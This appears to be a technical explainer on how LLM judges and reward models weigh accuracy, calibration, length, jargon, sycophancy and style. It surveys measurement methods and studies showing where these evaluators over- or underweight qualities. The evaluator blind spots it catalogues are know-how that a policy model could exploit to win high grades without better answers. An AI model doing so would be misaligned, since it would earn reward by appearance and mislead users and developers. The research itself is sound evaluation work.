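# Which qualities of a response AI evaluators underweight

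## What is an AI evaluator, and when does it underweight a quality?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares responses, usually ones written by another language model. On benchmarks, developers use evaluators to grade competing models' answers to the same questions, and they rank the models by those grades. In training, the grade is the reward, so the model shifts towards whatever earns a high grade. People used to do most of this work, but they cannot keep up with the volume. A deployed system can write a few thousand outputs in seconds, while Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that expert annotators needed substantial effort to cover that many in each dataset the paper used.

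A response can be good on some dimensions, such as completeness and style, and bad on another, such as accuracy. An evaluator combines these dimensions into one verdict, either a number or a choice, so it always weighs them against each other, even if nobody specified how. It underweights a dimension when that dimension affects the verdict less than its importance to the reader warrants. A blind spot is a type of flaw or question on which the evaluator is systematically wrong.

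### What an LLM judge takes in and puts out

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or to choose between two. The simplest prompt asks for a single score. For example, a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the judge a question and a response, and asks for some reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The template doesn't specify how much each quality counts, so the weighting depends on the judge.

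In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two responses and returns A or B, often with a short rationale. The order of the responses can sway the choice, so *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran every pair in both orders and counted a judge as robust only if it picked the better response both times.

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics contain 48,562 yes-or-no criteria across 5,000 test cases. Some criteria are negative, and a response loses points for meeting them. The judge never receives the weights. It can still miss a flaw, but whoever wrote the rubric decides how many points the flaw takes off.

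The prompt may also include a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early standard source on LLM judges, includes a prompt template with instructions to compare the response with the reference, correct any mistakes and then rate the response from 1 to 10. A reference helps most with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. It can make judgments worse when many different answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that giving judges of news summaries the source article raised the share of the judges' complaints that identified a real defect. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain.

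### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to output one number for a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a new one that produces a single score. The reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns the score in one pass, with no explanation. (The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the term more widely and includes models that write critiques.)

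The training data consist of pairs of responses in which a person, or another model, has picked the better one. Nobody supplies the scores themselves. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. In words, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a score $r$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

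Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over all pairs.

Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns, only differences between rewards have probabilistic meaning, not their absolute values. The data also record which response won but not why, so a reward model ends up with weights on accuracy, length and tone that no one wrote down.

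### The RLAIF loop

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on rewards or preferences that another model supplies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful text. They started with a model they had already fine-tuned on its own corrected answers.

That model wrote two responses to each prompt. A second model then read the conversation, both responses and one principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability that this second model, in effect an LLM judge, assigned to each response. They collected 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained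 a reward model on both sets. In each round of training that followed, the policy (the model being trained) sampled responses, the reward model scored them, and an update made high-scoring responses more likely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, applied the idea to summarisation and helpful dialogue as well, using an off-the-shelf language model to supply the preferences.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular update rule, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) derives it step by step. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to one prompt and the evaluator grades them all. The update then reinforces responses graded above the group's average, more strongly the further above it they are, and discourages those graded below it.

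The grade is all that reaches the policy, so an evaluator's weights matter well beyond the leaderboard.

### Flaws that go unseen and flaws that count for little

Suppose a judge prefers a response with a serious factual error to one without. We can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge missed the error or detected it but gave it little weight.

In an invented example, Response A is thorough and polished but states a factual error with full confidence. Response B is shorter and plainer, but it is accurate and frank about what is uncertain. Calibration here means how well the confidence a response expresses matches its chance of being right.

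| | Accuracy | Completeness | Calibration | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Judge's weight | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Response A's score | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Response B's score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A response's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the user's weights, A gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51, and B gets 0.80. With the judge's weights, A gets 0.825 and B gets 0.585, so the judge picks the response that the user would reject.

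This judge misses nothing, and it correctly scores A's accuracy at 0.4. But B's lead on accuracy adds only 0.075 to its total, A's lead on completeness cancels that exactly, and B's large lead on calibration adds nothing. A's entire winning margin of 0.24 therefore comes from style. Even if A's error were bad enough to reduce its accuracy score to zero, A would still win by 0.765 to 0.585.

Suppose a second judge uses the user's weights but misses A's error and scores A's accuracy as 1.0. A wins again, by 0.81 to 0.80. Pointing out the error would correct this judge's verdict, because A's score would drop to 0.51. The first judge already counted the error, so pointing it out would not change that verdict.

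No real judge contains such a table, so researchers have to estimate its weights from its verdicts. A weighted sum is also a simplification, because some errors ruin everything that depends on them, but both failures do occur in practice.

Kumar and colleagues describe a flaw that a judge could not detect from the answer alone. Someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a house. The system found three passages and replied that they weren't enough to work out a figure, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, which is understandable because declining to guess is usually right. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer. A better judge would have done little to make up for the missing passages. On a benchmark of claims to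 check against sources, three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

The best illustration of undercounting comes from school mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had language models mark real exam answers with a rubric and a reference solution in the prompt. One student simplified 2 sin x cos x to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" in its rationale, but still gave credit for the later steps and awarded 11 points out of 14, where the expert gave 2. In another case it identified both an incomplete proof and an incorrect sum, yet gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. These cases are hand-picked, but disagreement over how severely to penalise a mistake was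 also the largest group among the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more, accounting for 26 of them.

An evaluator can even give a quality negative weight, so that it rewards a response for lacking it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that had live passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error it met. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. The paper attributes this to "misvaluation" rather than inattention.

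Disagreements between judges also suggest that they weight qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked 19 judges for an overall winner and for separate verdicts on attributes such as specificity. Pairs of judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attribute verdicts, and pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home-workout plans was better overall, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Judges can agree on an attribute verdict and all be wrong, so these results are little evidence of whether they detect errors.

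Telling the two failures apart in a single case is harder than these examples suggest, because the judge's rationale is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked whether judges that had picked the right response could also identify what was wrong with the other one. On a hard set of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 44.4%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also warns that if the prompt asks for the score first, the judge generates reasons to fit the score it has already given.

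*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark designed so that the answer that looks better is actually worse. The judges' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier that read their internal activations reached 84.6%. Much of that could be length, since picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set. With length and eight other surface features removed, the classifier still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. So the activations held some information about which answer was better, even in judges that gave the wrong verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that the judges used this information. A flaw can leave a trace in a judge's activations without affecting its verdict, and it is then unclear whether the judge missed the flaw or gave it too little weight.

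### Too little by what standard?

In the worked example, the user's weights were given. In practice, someone has to determine how much a flaw should have lowered the score, and that amount can come from more than one source.

Ground truth can show whether a response has a flaw, but not how much that flaw should count against it. For some tasks, a program can check for the flaw, as with the instruction to use no commas in one benchmark that Pombal and colleagues used. A stray comma and a wrong drug dose are both verifiable failures, but they are not equally serious.

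Expert judgement does set how much a quality should count, and sometimes experts agree closely. In the mathematics study, a second person re-marked 50 of the exam answers with the same rubric. The two human marks matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert mark in 37.7% of cases and was off by at least two points in 28.7%, so a vague rubric cannot be the main explanation for the model's errors. Experts agree less in other subjects. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained raters assessed replies to people in distress. On one of the three qualities they rated, agreement between experts was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lay raters agreed even less, with coefficients between 0.08 and 0.27.

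How well an AI evaluator agrees with people can also depend on whether those people are experts. In dietetics and mental health, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with an LLM judge 80% of the time, significantly more often than subject experts did. That result concerns older models. In the 2026 study of emotional support, judges built on Qwen and Claude agreed fairly well with the average of the expert ratings (0.63 to 0.72), but the task was different, so the two results do not show a trend.

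Users also do not always prefer the response that is best for them. Someone who cannot check an answer may well prefer a confident one and be worse off for it. Users also differ in what they prefer. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that either of two responses could be the acceptable one, depending on the criterion. Judges built on Qwen3 models tended to favour the generally preferred response even when the prompt stated a criterion that favoured the other. The standard Bradley–Terry setup cannot represent differences between users because it assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a reward model should be designed for the average person, a subgroup or the individual.

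A claim that an evaluator underweights a quality is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard. The first judge in the example is bad for the user in the table, but its weight of 0.6 on style might be about right for someone who wants slogans for a poster.

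## How is the weight of a quality measured?

Researchers estimate an evaluator's weights in four main ways. They plant a flaw in a good response and check whether the score falls. They change a surface feature, such as length, and leave the content alone. They collect a separate score for each dimension and calculate how those scores predict the overall score. They also compare the evaluator's verdicts with an expert's. These methods measure slightly different things, so they can give different answers about the same evaluator.

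### Planting one flaw

The researcher takes a verified response and makes a copy with one flaw added. The evaluator scores each version separately. Since the flaw is the only difference, it must cause any consistent drop in score.

The usual summary is paired discrimination. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, define it as the chance that the flawed version scores below its twin, with ties counted half. If the flawed version scores lower in $W$ of $N$ pairs and $T$ pairs tie,

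$$D = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}.$$

A value of 0.5 is a coin flip, and 1 means that the evaluator ordered every pair correctly.

Outside an experiment, the evaluator sees one response, with no matched version to compare it to, and either flags it or doesn't. The detection rate is the share of flawed responses that it flags. This has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of clean responses that it also flags, because an evaluator that flags everything detects every flaw. One evaluator that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40.3% of clinical notes with a missing fact, but also 31.8% of clean notes.

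A judge can do well on paired discrimination and still be useless on single responses. Suppose a judge scores ten clean responses on a 100-point scale, then scores them again with the same kind of error planted in each. The score drops by one point in eight cases and stays the same in the other two.

| | Scores | Flagged (below 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 4 of 10 |
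| Flawed versions | 49, 54, 59, 64, 69, 75, 79, 84, 90, 94 | 4 of 10 |

Paired discrimination is high, at (8 + 1) / 10 = 0.9, but the judge flags 40% of the flawed responses and 40% of the clean ones, so a flag doesn't help identify flawed responses. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because no cut-off catches more than one extra flawed response. The clean responses differ from each other by up to 45 points for reasons unrelated to the error, so a one-point difference is too small to stand out.

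Paired discrimination is also a poor measure of weight. A judge that always took just one point off for a fatal drug dose would score a perfect 1.0. The average drop is more informative, and here it is 0.8 points out of 100. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if a flaw lowers a reward model's score by 0.2, the version without the flaw has only a 55% chance of being preferred. If the score doesn't drop at all, the test can't show whether the judge missed the flaw or detected it and gave it no weight.

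The main confound is that planted flaws differ in severity. If the factual errors in a test are glaring and the omissions trivial, the judge will seem to underweight omissions even if it weighs both correctly. One remedy is to grade each flaw's severity and compare flaws with the same grade, but the grades are themselves unreliable. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same clinical details barely agreed beyond chance (0.177 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written severity rubric, reached 0.662. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how serious language models' errors are, used a nine-level scale, but human ratings in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six levels.

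Planting a flaw cleanly is also hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without the checks, some of these failures would have looked like flaws that the judge missed.

### Rewriting one surface feature

The same method works for qualities that an evaluator may overweight. The researcher makes a response longer, friendlier or more heavily formatted without changing its claims, then measures how the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of judge biases, ran each judge before and after introducing a bias and reported a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. This rate is easy to compute but doesn't show the direction of the change. A rate of 90% could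 mean that one verdict in ten moved towards the longer answer, or that the judge changes one verdict in ten on any rerun.

For a reward model $R$ and a feature such as length, the quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{\text{with}}) - R(x, y_{\text{without}})\big].$$

Here $y_{\text{with}}$ and $y_{\text{without}}$ are versions of one response to prompt $x$ that differ only in the feature. Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, but language models rarely change only what the instructions specify. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review earned a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the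 typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typo corrections could explain the difference.

The remedy is to rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing their scores correctly shows that starting with a vowel has zero effect. As the researchers added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero.

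Comparing the average reward of long and short responses is worse still, because long responses in a dataset may also be better. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models of the time and found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with plain averages. They suggest that "length bias" may be largely an artefact of comparing averages. Their result is about 2024 models, but the same caution applies to any later study that only correlates length with reward.

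Rewriting twice works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward is additive. Typo correction meets the first condition, since the rewriter fixes typos in either direction. When the quality is length, the side effects may differ by direction, since a model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example and one asked to shorten it may delete a caveat. Some of the measured reward for length would then be a reward for content.

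To show that an evaluator gives accuracy too little weight, a researcher has to measure the effects of style and accuracy on the same scale. An effect of style alone is not enough evidence. For example, if polishing an answer adds two points and a factual error subtracts one, a polished answer with the error scores higher than an unpolished answer without it.

### Regressing the overall score on the parts

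The third method needs no edited responses. The judge scores many responses on each dimension and overall, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Their judges rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one reply. The basic model is

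$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in judgment $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the implied weight of that criterion and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. A second version adds squares and products of the criteria, so that an error could, for example, count for more in an unsafe answer. Schematic adherence is the share of variation in the overall scores that the better-fitting version explains.

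For GPT-4o-mini, 26.2% of the variation was unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight model from early 2025, the figure was 70.8% when the judge gave its reasoning and between 87.4% and 90.5% when it didn't. The benchmark's final rankings didn't show this unexplained variation, and the same kind of regression explained those rankings almost perfectly (99.8%).

DeepSeek may not have ignored the rubric. The prompt told judges to consider how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain", so a judge that followed instructions would not have one fixed set of weights. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a rating from the reply, which may have added noise. Without reasoning, this happened in 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's ratings, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

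The other finding, that the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, is a more basic problem for the method. If correctness and style always received the same score, then "all correctness", "all style" and "half of each" would predict the overall score equally well, and no amount of data could show which was right. At a correlation of 0.93, the weights can be estimated, but only very imprecisely. With two criteria, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 / (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 7.4 times what it would be if the criteria were uncorrelated, so a study would need about 7.4 times as many judgments to reach the same precision. The estimates would depend on the few responses whose correctness and style scores differ.

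Some of that correlation is real, because better models tend to be better at most things. Some may come from the prompt, where judges read that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Some is probably a halo effect, where a judge's general impression of the response affects every sub-score.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in essay marking as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the marker's severity. Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. To reduce halo, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also had its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. But when Feuer and colleagues used separate calls, the scores changed dramatically while the ranking of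 the models stayed largely the same.

### What the regression weights show in newer judges

*JudgeProfile*, the September 2026 study of how judges agree on attributes but differ on winners, is the largest application of this method. It used 21 judges, 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and 87 attributes. For each attribute, a judge answered in a separate call which response had more of it, and then answered again with the order swapped. Only answers that survived the swap counted. The researchers coded these as +1 for response A and −1 for response B, with 0 for no stable answer, and fitted

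$$\Pr(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}),$$

where $d_k$ is the judge's answer on attribute $k$, $w_k$ is that attribute's weight and $b$ captures any leaning towards A. The target was the judge's own overall choice, so the weights describe what predicts its verdicts, not what makes a response good. In the 19 judges with adequate attribute data, the fit predicted about 82% of held-out choices, and weights estimated from separate halves of the data matched closely.

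The table shows the average size of selected weights, ignoring sign, where 1 is the average for all 87 attributes. The last column shows how often judges found a stable difference.

| Attribute | Relative weight | Pairs with a stable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (counts against) | 5.37 | 12.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 34.9% |
| Strategy quality | 2.96 | 54.1% |
| Calibration | 1.94 | 37.7% |
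| Completeness | 1.29 | 49.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 40.1% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65.4% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 35.1% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 37.7% |

Evaluators may still underweight harm and accuracy despite this result. The weight of 5.37 applies only to harm that the judge detected, because a harm it misses is entered in the regression as a 0. The coding also ignores the size of an error, so a slightly wrong date counts the same as an invented court case. Verbosity has a small weight, but it differs in far more pairs than harmfulness does, so it can decide many more close comparisons.

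Correlated attributes are a problem here too. The list includes verbosity, elaboration, detail level, breadth and depth, and a longer answer will often have more of each. The regression can divide one preference for length among these five attributes and make them all look minor. It may likewise assign some of the weight of factual accuracy to final-answer correctness. The weights also depend on whose answers the regression uses. When the researchers replaced each judge's own answers with the majority answer of 19 judges, the average weight of harmfulness shrank from −5.71 to −2.54, and that of calibration rose from 1.92 to 3.26.

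Even with separate calls, the direction of influence is unclear. Two judges that chose the same winner agreed 91.9% of the time on which final answer was more correct, but two that chose different winners agreed only 66.0% of the time. For verbosity, the figures were 93.5% and 92.5%. Judges may choose different winners because they disagree about correctness, or a judge that prefers a response may be more inclined to call it correct, which is the halo effect again. The regression is equally consistent with both explanations.

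The averages also hide large differences between judges. With the majority answers as input, the largest positive weight was on formatting for Mistral Small and on following instructions for Gemma 4 31B.

We can call any of these weights too low only by comparing it with a weight fitted to a trusted standard. *JudgeProfile* also fitted weights to the labels in each dataset, using the judges' existing attribute answers. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved, so the judges had not made the best use of the information in their own answers when reaching their verdicts. However, the labels do not provide a consistent standard across datasets. Picking the more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

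### Comparing with expert verdicts

In the remaining method, experts grade a sample of responses without seeing the evaluator's scores, and the researcher compares those scores with the experts' grades, which serve as the standard. The flaws in the responses occur naturally and at their usual rates, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones to plant.

The usual agreement statistics miss much of how judges differ from humans. Sunkavalli had 12 judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which human markers had already scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' scores all correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Correlation ignores constant differences like these and doesn't show which quality the judge and the humans weigh differently.

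Simple percentage agreement is also misleading when most responses belong to one class. If 950 of 1,000 responses are harmless, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and misses every harmful response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement between judges can overstate their consistency for the same reason.

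A researcher can find the quality responsible by regressing the gap between the two verdicts on the dimension scores. In the earlier worked example, the judge gave style a weight of 0.6 and the user gave it 0.1, so each extra point of style would widen the gap by 0.5. Each extra point of accuracy would change it by 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35. A positive coefficient means that the judge overweights the quality by that expert's standard, and a negative one means that the judge underweights it. Reading individual rationales also helps, as it did with the exam answers that Mao and colleagues examined.

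Experts' scores are also imperfect. Sunkavalli found that two trained markers' scores for the same English essays correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set. On the two sets with separate trait scores, one of the two human markers showed at least as much halo as any judge. If experts' accuracy scores partly reflect how well a response reads, a judge with the same weakness will agree with them, and comparing their scores will not reveal it.

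## What do AI evaluators reward too much?

AI evaluators are usually suspected of giving too much credit for length, lists and headings, jargon, flattery, breadth without detail, and the style of particular language models. In an early test on deliberately flawed answers, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

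Testing whether AI evaluators reward these features too much requires human choices for comparison, because the features aren't flaws in themselves. A list, for example, is often the clearest way to answer a question.

### Five features, exaggerated one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five features. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the long version adds padding and the structured version is a numbered list. The jargon version replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophantic version praises the user's insightful question, and the vague version mentions several benefits without explaining any. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer back to a normal one, following Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite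 method.

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was the standard. For vagueness, the questions were about language-processing research and the three judges were the researchers themselves. The researchers then calculated two numbers for each evaluator. Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator chose the exaggerated version, and it should be close to the human share. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the evaluator disagreed with the human majority.

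Four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five features, the evaluators disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

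Lists were the exception, because the reward models did not overweight structure compared with people's preferences. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.

An AI evaluator can choose answers with a given quality about as often as people do and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Two evaluators that independently chose jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models' choices were not useful for predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

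### The training data and a partial repair

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 response pairs from it, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one contained a list. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can fit such data better by rewarding lists and jargon.

The reward models did not exaggerate the preference for jargon they had learned, since their 47.5% is slightly below the annotators' 54.4%. But people chose jargon much less often in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated. Another possible reason is that jargon tends to accompany real expertise in ordinary responses, but not when a rewriter adds it.

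The researchers used counterfactual data augmentation to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the response annotators had rejected. The label stayed the same, so the new pair trained the model to score the original winner above a loser with the added feature. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few ordinary examples mixed in.

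Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, but the change for length was −3.4 points (95% confidence interval −17.8 to +11.0), which could easily be noise. For structure and sycophancy, miscalibration rose by about 4 points, which was also within the noise. The reward models had not chosen responses with those two features more often than people did, so training against the features pushed the models too far the other way.

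The new pairs are also limited because the winner was already better before GPT-4o made the loser worse. An evaluator can learn from them not to prefer a bad answer for its jargon, but not how much to penalize jargon in a good answer.

### Which biases remain in newer reward models?

Developers have since trained reward models on data curated to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, all near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and a DeBERTa-based model from 2023. They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and still be correct. Each problem had a correct answer (about 171 words), an incorrect answer (about 184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect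 one. The last column shows the results after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

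The old model could not tell right answers from wrong ones and rewarded length. The four newer models penalise length, so padding a correct answer makes them more likely to prefer a wrong one. Some of that penalty may be deserved, because a small language model did the padding and could have muddled some steps while keeping the final answer. Even so, it is no longer safe to generalise that evaluators prefer longer answers.

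On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The two results are compatible because longer responses in a benchmark often contain more content, whereas padding adds only words.

The correction works on the reward model's internal state just before the final layer, a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged $\mathbf{h}$ over padded answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a "verbosity direction" $\mathbf{p}$. They then removed that direction from the internal state of every response:

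$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the final layer computes the reward as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, this subtracts $(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$ from it. The adjustment is large when a response lies far along the verbosity direction and the reward depends heavily on that direction. It can have either sign, so the same procedure can fix both a model that rewards length and one that penalises it. The procedure closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models, while the improvement in Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

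The same method reduced the penalty that all five models gave to correct answers that expressed uncertainty. It helped less with bias from the order in which a question lists its answer options, which Fein and colleagues were the first to report in reward models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B changed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option was listed first or last. The method reduced this difference only to 19.1 points.

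Sycophancy was hard to correct. In this test, the user's message includes a suggested answer, and the researchers counted only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, did so 58% of the time. Removing an "agreement direction" reduced some of these rates, but it also removed useful agreement, so the models lost information from users, who are often right. On one set of tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the rate at which correct suggestions fixed its own mistakes also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

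### The style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They concluded that style contaminates the rewards. That may be too strong, because the measure does not hold quality constant. If one language model writes better answers than the others, a perfect evaluator would also give higher scores to responses typical of it.

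Human verdicts help separate these explanations. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, had six language models generate casual conversations among several characters, on topics such as planning a heist. People and three LLM judges compared 319 pairs of conversations. Chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.113 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.140 for GPT-5.2 and 0.175 for Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement between people was also low, at 0.29, but the judges agreed with one another at 0.68, so they evidently shared a standard that people did not.

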